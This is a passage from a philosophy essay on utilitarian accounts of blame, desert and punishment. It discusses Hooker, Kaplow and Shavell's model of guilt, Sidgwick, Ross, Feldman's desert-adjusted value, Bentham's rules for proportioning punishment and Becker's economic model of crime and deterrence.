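Hooker thinks act-consequentialists have trouble with blame because they too recommend that people follow familiar rules in daily life. For example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you admit that you did because you follow a rule against lying. The truth annoys her, and a lie would have had slightly better effects. Act-consequentialists have to say that you acted wrongly by following the procedure they recommend, and that whether to blame you depends on what blaming you would achieve. On their view, it might even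 be best to blame someone who followed the procedure and also did the right act. Hooker grants that these claims are consistent, but he finds the combination extremely counterintuitive.

### A model of guilt and pride

Hooker compares the costs and benefits of codes informally. Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, do it with an economic model. They imagine a planner who can teach people to feel guilty about some acts and proud of avoiding them, and who wants to maximise social welfare. (They call the second feeling "virtue".)

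In each situation a person either does some act or refrains. Doing it gives the person a benefit u and causes others a harm h. It also causes guilt g, while refraining brings pride v. The person does the act if u − g is greater than v, or in other words if

u > g + v.

If guilt and pride took no effort to teach, the planner would want people to do the act only when u > h. But Kaplow and Shavell assume that both feelings take effort to teach, and that people can feel only so much of either because feelings tend to dull with repetition. They also assume that the planner has to set the same levels of guilt and pride for every act in a broad group. For example, parents can teach a child to feel guilty about lying, but not to feel a different amount of guilt for every lie.

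Let p be the probability that a situation belongs to a certain group, and let F be the share of situations in the group in which people refrain. That group's contribution to welfare is

W = p × [average of (u − h − g) over those who act × (1 − F) + v × F] − a(g) − b(v),

where a(g) and b(v) are the costs of teaching guilt and pride. The planner adds up W for all the groups and makes the total as large as possible within two limits. The guilt that people actually feel, which is the sum of p × g × (1 − F) over all groups, cannot exceed a fixed amount G. The pride they feel, the sum of p × v × F, cannot exceed V.

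Wherever it is best to teach some guilt, the planner should stop at the level where a little more would cost as much as it gained:

p × [(H + λg − μv) × f − (1 + λ)(1 − F)] = a′(g).

Here f measures how many people are just at the point of being deterred, H is the average harm their acts would do, and λ and μ measure how scarce guilt and pride are. Deterring one more act prevents harm H and saves some guilt, but uses up some pride. More guilt also makes everyone who still does the act feel worse, and a′(g) is the added burden of teaching a little more of it. The condition for pride is the same except that (1 − μ)F replaces −(1 + λ)(1 − F), and the term on the right is the added burden of teaching more pride.

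Kaplow and Shavell give an example with no pride and no shortage of guilt. One situation in ten belongs to the group, so p = 0.1. The harm averages 1, whatever the benefit to the person acting. That benefit ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 are the most common, so that f = 1 − g and 1 − F = 0.5 − g + 0.5g². Teaching costs 0.0375 for each extra unit of guilt. The condition becomes

0.1 × (0.5 − 0.5g²) = 0.0375,

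which gives g = 0.5.

Out of 1,000 such occasions, people would refrain on 500 even without guilt, because the act does not benefit them. Guilt deters them on another 375, and on the remaining 125 they go ahead and feel guilty. This prevents 375 units of harm. Subtracting about 83 units for lost benefits, 62.5 for guilt and 187.5 for teaching leaves a net gain of about 42. The best level of guilt is half the average harm, because guilt takes effort to teach and is unpleasant to feel. In other cases the best level may be higher than the average harm, because people whom guilt deters never feel it, so a harsher conscience can mean less guilt overall.

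Treating unlike acts alike prevents some beneficial acts and allows some harmful ones. Someone who would gain 0.4 from a lie that does 0.1 of harm will not tell it, though telling it would be better. Someone who would gain 0.6 from a lie that does 1.5 of harm will tell it. And a person who gains 0.6 from a lie that does 0.1 of harm acts for the best but still feels guilty. A planner could avoid such cases by teaching only the Golden Rule, with guilt in proportion to harm. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people would have to make difficult calculations and would bias them in their own favour. Many would also go on doing harmful things, and the guilt they felt about small matters would leave less guilt for serious ones.

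The model also explains why people feel guilty about some things and proud of others. If 95 people in 100 keep a rule, the planner can enforce it by making the 5 who break it feel guilty, rather than making the 95 who keep it feel proud. When hardly anyone will do something, pride is the better incentive because only those few need to feel it. This fits how people feel guilty for jumping a queue but not proud of waiting in one, and it supports Sidgwick's advice to praise conduct that is better than average.

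Open blame serves the same purpose as guilt but depends on other people. Kaplow and Shavell note that it works only if somebody knows what the wrongdoer did and is willing to say something, and if the wrongdoer cares. They suggest that teaching people to feel guilty about an act also makes them disapprove when others do it, which would explain why people bother to blame each other.

The model's conclusions are about which feelings to teach, and an act utilitarian could accept them all. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *Human Nature and the Best Consequentialist Moral System*, likewise ask which acts people should "deem" right and wrong. A rule utilitarian also claims that an act really is wrong if the best code would have people deem it wrong.

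### Does wrongness depend on the wrong facts?

The numerical example illustrates an objection to that further claim. If the burden of teaching each unit of guilt rose from 0.0375 to 0.05, the best code would attach no guilt to the acts. A rule utilitarian who ties wrongness to guilt would then have to say that the acts had stopped being wrong because children had become harder to teach, even though the acts still did the same harm to the same victims.

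A rule utilitarian can reply that the burden of teaching a rule matters mainly where ordinary opinion is also unsure, such as on how much people must give to strangers. Murder and assault do so much harm that no realistic burden of teaching would make it best to allow them. This is probably true of human beings as they are, but it is less convincing as an account of why assault is wrong, since most people would say that assault would still be wrong among creatures who could hardly learn to feel guilty about it. The rule utilitarian could say that such creatures would not have a morality at all, or could count only the burden of following rules, not of teaching them. But leaving out the burden of teaching would remove one of the main reasons for limiting our duties.

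David Lyons raised a related objection, which Douglas Portmore later pressed against Derek Parfit. Hooker describes a rule that requires everyone to make some sacrifice for the environment. If nobody else complies, a person who follows the rule gives something up and achieves nothing, yet the theory seems to require the sacrifice because it would do good if everyone made it. Parfit replied that we should choose rules that work best across different levels of acceptance, and that one of these would be not to make sacrifices that do no good at all. This deals with the case but makes the code more complicated.

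### The collapse objection

Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes a well-known dilemma in which rule-consequentialism either collapses into act-consequentialism or is inconsistent. We can apply this to blame by starting with a rule that people should reproach drivers who read messages at the wheel. Reproaching Owen, who shrugs off criticism, does more harm than good, so it seems we could improve the rule by adding an exception for drivers like him. We could then add exceptions for drivers who are already sorry and for every other case in which a reproach would do harm. Under the resulting rule, people should reproach drivers only when this does the most good, which is what act utilitarianism already requires. If the rule utilitarian refuses to add the exceptions, people will have to blame even when they know it does harm,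 which seems inconsistent with choosing the rule for its good effects.

The best reply to the charge that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism is that rules with many exceptions are hard to teach. People would have to learn each exception and apply it to friends and enemies alike, and others would have to trust them to do so. An exception for people who shrug off criticism would also give everyone a reason to learn to shrug it off. So the rule that would do best if everyone applied it perfectly may do worse once real people have internalised it. This reply would fail for perfectly informed and impartial people who could learn any rule without effort, and for them the two theories might well coincide.

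A code can count Owen as blameworthy without requiring anyone to reproach him. It can have a separate rule about when to speak up, which might allow people to keep quiet when a reproach is plainly pointless. But this rule will have to be fairly simple, so it will sometimes recommend a reproach that does slightly more harm than silence would.

Hooker accepts such results but denies that they are inconsistent. He thinks they would be inconsistent if rule-consequentialists began with an overriding commitment to producing the most good. He instead argues that the theory fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals and explains those convictions by a single impartial principle. In his theory, the duty to prevent disasters overrides a rule when keeping it would do serious enough harm. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* also concludes that the objection is serious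 but not fatal, and that we have to compare the theory as a whole with its rivals.

Hooker's reply is less useful to a pure utilitarian. Owen's distress is a real harm, and if nobody would hear of an exception made for him, it is hard to see what effect could justify the reproach. John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it describes Hooker's position, but someone who believes that only effects count still needs a reason to accept that position. A pure utilitarian could adopt Hooker's code as the best guide to everyday blaming and still judge whether each reproach was right by its own effects, but this is act utilitarianism.

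### Group wrongs with no member at fault

Parfit's rule against useless sacrifices also allows a group to do badly without anyone breaking a rule. Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Collective Blameworthiness and the Group's Perspective*, imagine parents who can each pay a school tax or spend the money on private teaching. If enough paid, the town could keep a public school that would educate the children well. Far too few pay, so one more payment would not save the school and would leave that parent's children with no education. Each parent therefore has good reason to buy private teaching, though it is considerably worse than the school would have been. Blomberg and Petersson think the parents may together violate an obligation to keep the school going, though none of them violates an individual one.

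This creates a difficulty for anyone who, like Mill, connects wrongness with guilt. Blomberg and Petersson describe a "Millean view" on which blame aims to make people feel guilty, and guilt is unpleasant enough to count as a basic form of punishment. A town can feel guilty only through its members. Blaming the parents as a group therefore seems unfair, because it punishes a mother for something that was not her fault. It also seems incoherent, because feeling guilty involves accepting that one was at fault.

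Some philosophers answer that a group's guilt implies nothing about its members, or that members should feel something else, such as shame or disappointment. Blomberg and Petersson try to preserve the link between a group's guilt and its members' guilt. They argue that people can consider what to do from a group's point of view, asking "what should we do?" and then working out their own part. As an individual, the mother should pay for the private teaching, but as one of the parents she should pay the tax. She can therefore feel guilty as one of the parents about what they failed to do, while rightly believing that she did nothing wrong as an individual. This differs from embarrassment on someone else's behalf because she identifies with the group that failed.

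This answers the charge of incoherence better than the charge of unfairness, because the guilt is just as unpleasant when she feels it as a member of a group. For a rule utilitarian, the fairness of this guilt matters only through its effects, so the question is whether a code that taught people to feel it would do more good than one that did not. It might if the parents' guilt led them to meet and agree to all pay next year. If they had no prospect of organising, the guilt would only make them unhappy and, if Kaplow and Shavell are right about the limits of guilt, less able to feel guilty about things they could change.

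## Desert: why utilitarians give it no weight of its own

Neither act nor rule utilitarians give any independent weight to what a wrongdoer deserves, and many people think this leaves out the most important thing. Utilitarians have three main replies: that nobody could deserve to suffer without a kind of free will that people lack, that nobody could measure what anyone deserves, and that suffering that helps nobody is a pure loss. Sidgwick made versions of all three points in *Methods of Ethics*, and Klampfer's *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility* (2014) restates the first two in numbered premises.

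### Desert without free will

Klampfer's argument about free will runs as follows.

1. A person can deserve something on some basis only if they are responsible for that basis.
2. Responsibility requires libertarian free will.
3. Nobody has libertarian free will, because the world is deterministic.
4. So nobody is responsible for anything.
5. So nobody deserves anything, including praise and blame.

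Suppose the laws of nature and the state of the world before the driver was born determined that she would read her message and hit the pedestrian. By this argument, she wasn't responsible for reading it, so she doesn't deserve reproach.

The world may not be deterministic, but Skelton, in *Sidgwick on Free Will and Ethics*, reports Roger Crisp's suggestion that the reasoning still works if every action is either determined or random. Smart used much the same dilemma against libertarian freedom.

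Sidgwick did not decide whether people have free will. He thought that the case for determinism was very strong, but that people deciding what to do see the choice as open. He claimed that the ordinary notions of merit, demerit and responsibility assume free will, so a determinist has to drop or redefine them. He proposed that calling someone "responsible" for a harmful act should mean that it is right to punish them for it, primarily so that fear of punishment will keep them and others from similar acts.

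This has the same problem as Sidgwick's utilitarian interpretation of desert, since people can be guilty even when punishing them would do no good. Sidgwick was offering a replacement for the ordinary notion, so a conflict with ordinary usage doesn't refute him. But a utilitarian who still wants to call such people culpable will need something like Jackson's test, which is based on the expected utility of what they did.

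Sidgwick expected the change to make little practical difference. A determinist would lose remorse, so far as it involves blaming himself as the ultimate source of the wrong, but could still dislike his faults and try to correct them. People take at least as much trouble over their bodily and intellectual defects, he says, though they feel no remorse for them. Skelton answers that some people might lack the imagination for this and would give up remorse without finding anything to replace it.

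Compatibilists deny that responsibility requires libertarian free will. Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. In one case of this kind, a man decides to shoot his neighbour, unaware that a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him do it if he had hesitated. He doesn't hesitate, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided the shooting, yet he seems as responsible as any other murderer, because he acted on his own decision. Other compatibilists consider how well a person responds to reasons. The driver understood the danger, and she would have left her phone alone if she had seen a police car. A police car would have made no difference if she had been having a seizure, and this contrast is real even if determinism is true.

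A utilitarian can accept all these distinctions, since they help predict whom blame will influence. The compatibilist must also show that someone who meets the conditions deserves to be worse off, which is harder, but showing that such a person does not deserve it is equally hard. Klampfer admits that philosophers have settled none of this and claims only that determinism will threaten the ordinary notion of responsibility until they do.

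Determinism also does not lead directly to Sidgwick's definition. Skelton cites the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, a determinist who thought that praise and blame are the "appropriate reactions" to good and bad actions, not merely useful ways to promote virtue. To reach the utilitarian conclusion, determinists need a further reason to reject Ross's view.

### Effort and luck

Sidgwick first raises the problem of measuring desert when he discusses rewards. If we reward people for their results, we partly reward good luck. If we reward skill, we reward what they inherited or what their teachers gave them, and perhaps we should reward the teachers instead. Good moral dispositions also come partly from parents. This leaves voluntary effort, but a determinist will say that effort has outside causes too. It would then seem ideally just for everyone to be equally happy. Sidgwick sees no reason to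 limit this to human beings, and he calls the result a "precipice of paradox".

People who believe in free will avoid the paradox but face a practical problem, which Klampfer sets out in steps.

1. People deserve things only for conscious effort, because luck has a large influence on what they achieve.
2. Conscious effort comes partly from free choice and partly from natural gifts and social advantages that nobody deserves.
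3. To treat people as they deserve, we would have to separate these contributions.
4. We cannot do this with enough precision or confidence.
5. So we can never sufficiently justify a claim about what someone deserves, and we should not base responsibility on such claims.

Suppose two drivers each glance at a phone. One is impulsive and grew up with parents who texted while driving. The other is calm and had careful parents. If temperament and upbringing account for a tenth of the impulsive driver's lapse, she deserves nearly as much blame as the calm one, but if they account for nine tenths, she deserves very little. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out.

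Klampfer has other grounds for doubt. He cites Norvin Richards's point that a wrongdoer may be far more culpable than anyone has evidence for, in which case nobody is entitled to criticise her as harshly as she deserves. He also quotes the psychologist N. T. Feather, who notes that our judgements of what people deserve may depend on whether we like them and which social groups they belong to.

Sidgwick finds similar difficulties in measuring the gravity of crimes. People think an offence less serious if the offender had no moral training, or had an admirable motive, like someone who leads a hopeless rebellion for the good of the country. But they are unwilling to reduce the punishment in proportion. The harm a crime does is not a good measure either. Much of that harm is the alarm it causes, and a perfectly secret crime causes none, yet people don't think secrecy makes a crime less serious.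 One could instead measure gravity by the harm such acts would generally do if they went unpunished, but Sidgwick replies that this is really a utilitarian standard.

But the impulsive driver may deserve some blame even if we cannot find out exactly how much. A retributivist could conclude that we should punish leniently, to avoid giving anyone more than they deserve. Skelton adds that we can often make reasonable judgements about how much of an act was due to free choice, even if we sometimes get them wrong. One reform that Sidgwick himself mentions, giving children of every class access to the best education, would make these judgements easier, because circumstances would then explain fewer of the differences between them.

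Utilitarians have a measurement problem too, because they have to compare amounts of pleasure and pain to work out whether a punishment is worthwhile. Sidgwick admitted that this is difficult. Skelton suggests Sidgwick could reply that we need to know only in general what encourages or discourages people. This is plausible, but if rough knowledge is good enough for a utilitarian, it should also be good enough for a retributivist who thinks that assault deserves more punishment than petty theft.

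Someone who believes in desert can also deny that it depends only on effort. On a more familiar view, the impulsive driver deserves blame because she knowingly put other people in danger. She can deserve that blame even if she did not deserve her temperament or her parents.

Sidgwick also argues that people punish as utilitarians would, whatever they believe about desert. After a civil war they demand the execution of even the most patriotic rebels, and after a railway accident they want severe punishment for oversights that they would otherwise have thought trivial. But anger would explain the demand after an accident at least as well as a wish to prevent another one. Skelton also points out that a retributivist can allow the punishment of careless people who had some control over what they did.

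### Suffering that helps nobody

Even if people have free will and we can measure what they deserve, a utilitarian will deny that their suffering is in any way good. For Sidgwick, benevolence gives us a reason not to cause suffering unless it leads to some benefit. Retribution has no benefit apart from any tendency to prevent crime. So if justice requires retribution, justice conflicts with benevolence, and punishment becomes what Sidgwick calls a "purely useless evil".

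Sidgwick also suggests where the idea of retribution comes from. Someone who receives a kindness feels that they ought to return it, and if we leave out who helped whom, we get the general principle that good deeds ought to be rewarded. Retribution is similarly "Resentment universalised". An injured person wants to return the injury, and if we leave out who injured whom, we get the principle that wrongdoers ought to suffer. People once considered private revenge a duty. Plato rejected this, and Christian societies officially reject it too, but Sidgwick thinks the old conviction survives in popular ideas about criminal justice. He has an "instinctive and strong moral aversion" to it, though he concedes that it is perhaps still the more common view.

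Retributivists can accept that benevolence counts against such a punishment, because they think justice counts in favor of it. Sidgwick's history of the idea does not refute them, since he traces the rewarding of good deeds to gratitude in the same way and expresses no aversion to that.

Suppose a murderer is shipwrecked alone on an island and will die there without meeting anyone again. Would it be better if he had a toothache? Even people who believe in desert may hesitate to say yes, because the toothache has nothing to do with the murder. They may be more willing to say that he ought to feel guilty.

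In *Desert of Blame*, Clarke defends a modest view of desert on which guilt is the main kind of suffering that people deserve. It is fitting to fear a tiger but not one's own shadow. Similarly, resentment and guilt are fitting only if the person they are directed at is blameworthy. Clarke argues that whatever makes someone blameworthy also makes them deserve these emotions. He considers this a matter of justice, because it is unjust to blame the innocent. On this view, the murderer on the island deserves a painful awareness that he is to blame for killing someone.

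Clarke thinks this commits him to much less than critics of desert suppose. The murderer can deserve to feel guilty without deserving to have anyone inflict guilt on him. His guilt makes things better in one respect, because it is just, but the pain is still bad. There is some reason to blame every wrongdoer for every wrong, but it is usually weak, and people have better things to do. Clarke says that someone who spent their time getting others to blame the people who deserved it would be an "unbearable busy-body".

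Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, but agrees that painful remorse can be morally fitting. Clarke asks how deserved remorse differs from fitting remorse. For Pereboom, the difference is that if wrongdoers deserved pain, other people would have some permission to impose it for its own sake. Clarke allows that there may be a reason to bring about deserved remorse, but thinks the reasons against causing pain will often be stronger.

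This is a very mild form of basic desert, but a pure utilitarian still has to reject it. Clarke mentions Douglas Portmore's view that it is morally problematic to take a pill to get rid of guilt. If the murderer found such a pill on the island, a pure utilitarian would have to say he should take it. Clarke would say that something of value would be lost if he did, though perhaps not enough to settle the matter.

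Clarke says he is explaining the idea of desert, not proving that people deserve blame. He does argue that his view accounts for the injustice of blaming an innocent person, even if she never finds out. A utilitarian can say that someone who silently resents her is mistaken, since she has done nothing wrong, but can't call a harmless mistake an injustice. How much this matters depends on how sure one is that secret resentment wrongs people. Clarke does not extend his argument to punishment, so a retributivist would need a further argument to justify fines or prison.

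### Two worlds with equal happiness

Ross gave a better-known argument for desert, one that does not depend on guilt, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and vice and equal amounts of pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better. If they are right, total happiness cannot be the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* lists happiness in proportion to merit as one of his four intrinsic goods, along with virtue, knowledge and pleasure. Ross considered this proportion less valuable than virtue.

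A utilitarian can reply that we are used to a world in which rewarding good people encourages good behaviour. Ross tells us to ignore such effects, but our reactions may still reflect them. This may explain why people prefer the world in which good people are happy, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Ross also changes two things at once. Someone might prefer the first world only because the virtuous people in it are happy. To test the case for retribution, we should keep the virtuous people happy in both worlds and ask whether the vicious people should be happy or miserable. Some who agree with Ross about his original worlds would then prefer everyone to be happy. His example is therefore better evidence that desert matters when we distribute happiness than that it is ever good to make someone suffer.

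### Adding desert to the sum

A consequentialist can accept Ross's judgement by changing the account of what makes an outcome good. The following formula is only an illustration and not any philosopher's actual proposal. It adapts the earlier formula for the driver so that a mismatch with desert counts only half:

V = sum of [w − 0.5 × |w − d|].

Here w is a person's well-being, d is the level they deserve, and |w − d| is the gap between the two. Suppose a world contains one virtuous person, who deserves +10, and one vicious person, who deserves −10.

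| World | Virtuous person's well-being | Vicious person's well-being | Total well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | −10 | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| Both fairly happy | +4 | +4 | 8 | −2 |

In the matching world everyone gets what they deserve, so V is 10 − 10 = 0. In the reversed world each person is 20 units away from what they deserve, so V is (−10 − 10) + (10 − 10) = −20. A pure utilitarian considers the two worlds equally good, but the formula ranks the matching world higher, as Ross does.

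The formula multiplies each unit of well-being by 1.5 if it goes to someone who has less than they deserve, and by 0.5 if it goes to someone who has more. By this formula, we should help the virtuous person in the reversed world unless we could do more than three times as much good for the vicious one.

Feldman (1995), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, defends a theory of this general kind, in which the value of a pleasure or pain depends both on how much of it a person receives and on how much they deserve. He is answering the objection that utilitarianism permits unjust distributions. His example divides people into Haves, who have always enjoyed a lot of pleasure, and Have Nots. If a new benefit would give the Haves slightly more pleasure than it would give the Have Nots, a pure utilitarian must give it to the Haves. A consequentialist who counts desert can give it to the Have Nots,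 provided they deserve it more, and still claim to produce the best outcome. According to *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Feldman argues that consequentialists need give little or no weight to undeserved happiness.

Shelly Kagan uses a similar idea to argue that equality has no value in itself. Suppose the virtuous person has 8 and the vicious person has 0. The vicious person is worse off, so anyone who values equality has a reason to help them first. But the vicious person already has 10 more than they deserve, while the virtuous person has 2 less. If it seems better to help the virtuous person, perhaps we care about equality only when people are equally deserving.

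The table also shows what is lost by counting desert. When both people are fairly happy, they have 8 more units of well-being in total than in the matching world, and the virtuous person still has a decent life. But V is lower, so someone who followed the formula would give up the 8 units for a better match with desert. They would also have to abandon the utilitarian principle that each person's well-being counts equally.

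They would not, however, have to think that hurting the vicious person is good in itself. If the vicious person's well-being rises from −10 to 0, their contribution to V rises from −10 to −5, so it is still better overall if they are less miserable. Hurting someone who has more than they deserve would improve matters by itself, as it can for Moore, only if we multiplied the gap by more than 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, hurting such a person lowers V by half as much as it would if desert didn't count, so someone must still benefit for the harm to improve matters.

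To use any such formula, we also need a value of d for each person, which raises the difficulties about free will and measurement again. If everyone deserved the same level of well-being, the formula would favour people below that level over people above it. This would be a little like the equal happiness that Sidgwick thought a determinist's ideal of justice would require.

Feldman's critics disagree about whether anyone can repair his theory. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, argues that it violates two crucial requirements but that Feldman's basic ideas could lead to a more plausible theory. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* distinguishes a theory about how closely people's well-being fits what they deserve from a theory about how deserving they are. Suppose one person has 90 units of well-being and deserves 100, while another has 0 and deserves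 10. Each has 10 less than they deserve, so if only fit matters, they have equal claims. If how deserving they are matters, the person who deserves 100 may have the stronger claim. The paper rejects both theories and a combination of them.

*Justicized consequentialism* objects that a theory like Feldman's is not fully consequentialist, because we cannot explain the value of justice without relying on principles of duty. Such a theory at least risks circularity. If people deserve less because they have acted wrongly, we must know which acts were wrong before we can work out V. But a consequentialist decides which acts are wrong by comparing outcomes, and on this theory the comparison depends on what people deserve. A defender could base desert on people's motives instead, so that someone deserves less for being cruel or indifferent, whether or not their acts were wrong.

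Counting desert may not even prevent the injustices it was supposed to prevent. *Readjusting Utility for Justice* (2000) argues that versions of the old counterexamples still apply to Feldman's theory. Suppose an innocent woman has 10 units of well-being and deserves 10, and the authorities can frame her, which would reduce her to −10. The illustrative formula counts her loss of 20 units as 30. Suppose also that seven other people deserve 10 but have only 5, and that each would gain 3 units from her conviction. The formula counts their total gain of 21 units as 31.5. V rises by 1.5, so framing her is right on this theory, just as it is for a pure utilitarian. The extra weight on her loss makes no difference because the others have less than they deserve, so their gains receive the same extra weight.

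## How much to punish: Bentham's calculation and the evidence on deterrence

Utilitarians need a way to decide how severe a sentence should be without appealing to desert. Jeremy Bentham worked one out in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had printed in 1780 and published in 1789. He starts from the premise, in the chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, that "all punishment in itself is evil", and concludes that the law should use it only to prevent some greater evil.

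### When punishment does more harm than good

Bentham describes four kinds of case in which the law should not punish. Punishment is groundless if the act did no harm overall, for example because the person affected freely consented to it, or because it averted a worse disaster. It is inefficacious if the threat could not have prevented the act. This covers laws passed after the event and laws that nobody has heard of, as well as infancy, insanity and accident. Punishment is unprofitable if it causes more harm than it prevents, and needless if something less harmful would work as well. Bentham thought it was usually needless to punish people for spreading harmful doctrines, which a government should answer in print.

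To find out whether a punishment is unprofitable, we have to add up its harms, which Bentham divides into four kinds. People who obey the law lose whatever they would have gained by breaking it. People who break it worry that they will be punished. Convicted offenders suffer the punishment itself, and their families and friends suffer with them.

Suppose a town bans reading messages while driving. A thousand drivers obey, and the inconvenience reduces their well-being by 0.1 units each, or 100 in total. Fifty disobey and lose 1 unit each through worry, or 50 in total. The police catch ten of them, who lose another 5 units each from being punished, or 50 in total, and their families lose 10 between them. The total loss is 210 units, and the suffering of the people punished makes up less than a quarter of it. If each collision reduces well-being by 100 units, the ban has to prevent at least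 three collisions to do more good than harm.

Special circumstances can make a punishment do more harm. Bentham mentions many offenders at once, anger among the public or foreign governments, and an offender whose services the community can't easily replace. A town's only surgeon might therefore escape a prison sentence that a clerk would serve for the same crime, though the surgeon is no less guilty.

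The crimes that punishment prevents count in its favor. Punishment can make the offender no longer want to offend, which Bentham calls reformation, or unable to offend, which he calls disablement and criminologists now call incapacitation. It can also frighten other people out of offending, which he calls example and we now call general deterrence. He thought example was the most important because there is only one offender, but many other people may be tempted.

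A punishment can deter other people by looking worse than it is, without adding to the offender's suffering. As Sverdlik explains in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), Bentham therefore valued "exemplarity", a punishment's property of appearing more painful to observers than it really is. A retributivist has no reason to want this, since a punishment that only looks severe would not give serious wrongdoers what they deserve.

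Punishment may also please the victim and other people who are angry about the crime. Bentham counts this pleasure as a benefit, but he thinks we should never punish just to produce it, because it is never as great as the offender's pain. This empirical claim is less secure when the audience is very large. If a million people each got 0.001 units of pleasure from seeing a hated man go to prison, their pleasure would total 1,000 units. A utilitarian could reply that encouraging people to enjoy others' suffering has bad effects later, but could not dismiss the pleasure as irrelevant.

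### Proportion to temptation, not to guilt

Montesquieu and Cesare Beccaria had already called for punishments in proportion to crimes. *The Rationale of Punishment*, which Bentham's editors compiled from his manuscripts of the late 1770s, describes this maxim as "more oracular than instructive" until someone explains what the proportion is. Bentham explains it with thirteen rules, most of which follow from the aim of preventing crime with as little suffering as possible.

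Bentham's first rule is that the punishment must outweigh the "profit" of the offence, meaning whatever the offender gains from it. A smaller punishment would not deter anyone, so the suffering would be wasted. More harmful offences may justify more punishment to prevent them. Someone choosing between two offences should face a heavier penalty for the worse one, and someone already committed to an offence should have a reason not to do more damage. The fifth rule is that no punishment should be greater than these purposes require.

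Bentham then adjusts the penalty because the profit of a crime is usually immediate and certain, while the punishment is neither. The penalty must be larger if offenders are less likely to be caught, or if it will come long after the crime. When the offence is probably a habit, the penalty must also outweigh the profit of earlier offences that went undetected. If a forger makes 10 units of profit from each batch of coins and typically produces 20 batches before the police find him, a penalty of 50 for the one batch they can prove would still leave him with a profit of 150, so by Bentham's reasoning the penalty must exceed 200.

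Bentham bases the penalty on how attractive forgery is, while retributivists base it on how culpable the forger was. The two approaches often agree, because more harmful crimes usually deserve more punishment and are also more important to prevent. They disagree about two thieves who steal the same sum with the same intentions, one in front of many witnesses and the other where nobody is likely to see. The thieves seem equally guilty, but Bentham's rules call for a heavier penalty in the second case. In *Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism*, Sverdlik likewise argues that utilitarianism could favour penalties either more or less severe than an eye for an eye.

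In a rule closer to ordinary ideas of fairness, Bentham wants judges to consider how sensitive each offender is, because the same sentence can hurt one person much more than another. His last rule limits all the others. Legislators should leave out refinements that do less good than the confusion they cause, because a system of penalties too complicated to remember will not influence people.

### Becker's model

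Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article he first published in 1968, turned this kind of reasoning into economics. Gary Becker assumes that people commit a crime when they expect more utility from it than from anything else they could do with their time. If p is the probability of conviction, f the penalty in money or its equivalent, and Y the person's income from the offence, including any enjoyment, then the expected utility of the crime is

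EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Suppose an offender gains 100 from a crime, keeps the proceeds even if convicted, and could get nothing from any alternative. Suppose also that she is risk-neutral, which means that she cares only about the average result and not about how uncertain it is. If the chance of conviction is 20 per cent, she expects

0.2 × (100 − f) + 0.8 × 100 = 100 − 0.2f,

so the penalty must exceed 500 to deter her. If the chance is 50 per cent, she expects 100 − 0.5f, and any penalty above 200 is enough.

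A government could use either combination, and Becker's next question is which one is better for society. He defines the total loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain from them. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the total loss to society from punishment. There are pO convictions, and society's loss from each is b times the offender's loss. For a fine, b is about 0, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is more than 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

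Becker's D includes the criminal's own gains, as a utilitarian sum must, but he measures gains and losses in income rather than well-being. A fine of 500 may take much more well-being from a poor driver than it gives to the taxpayers who receive it, so a pure utilitarian should not assume that fines cause no net loss.

Now suppose that 100 people will commit the crime whatever the government does, because each gains more than 100 from it, and that each conviction costs the police and courts 40.

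| Chance of conviction | Penalty | Expected penalty per offence | Convictions | Cost of convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 20 | 800 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 40 |

If everyone is risk-neutral, all three policies deter the same people and impose the same total punishment, 10,000 units. They differ only in the cost of convictions. Becker concludes that, for such offenders, the government should make the chance of conviction almost zero and the penalty enormous. The argument is even stronger for people who dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge loss deters them more than a large chance of a small one.

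Becker did not recommend this policy, because he did not think offenders were like that. Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early statistical studies of American states agreed. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least at the penalties they actually face. Making sentences harsher while reducing the chance of conviction would then increase crime, so the best policy combines a moderate chance of conviction with moderate sentences. Whether a utilitarian should favour very harsh sentences therefore depends partly on how people respond to them.

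### What deters people

Bentham had almost no evidence about deterrence. Sverdlik notes that he relied on general beliefs about the psychology of potential criminals, though he had hoped since 1778 that the government would collect statistics on crime. In 1798 he sketched a cost-benefit analysis of policing the roads outside cities.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the modern research in 2013 and updated his review in *Deterrence* (Nagin). He gives little weight to the studies of the 1960s and 1970s, which compared crime rates in different states. Punishment may affect crime, but crime also affects how harshly states punish, and these studies could not separate the two effects. They also could not separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders locked up. This is a problem for Becker, since the studies he cited also used state data.

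Nagin relies instead on studies in which the threat of punishment changed for some people but not for others like them. Under California's "three strikes" law, people convicted of two serious felonies faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had also been tried for a second serious felony but were convicted of a lesser offence. The first group's arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower. But Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the cost of the extra imprisonment was probably far greater than the benefit of preventing those crimes.

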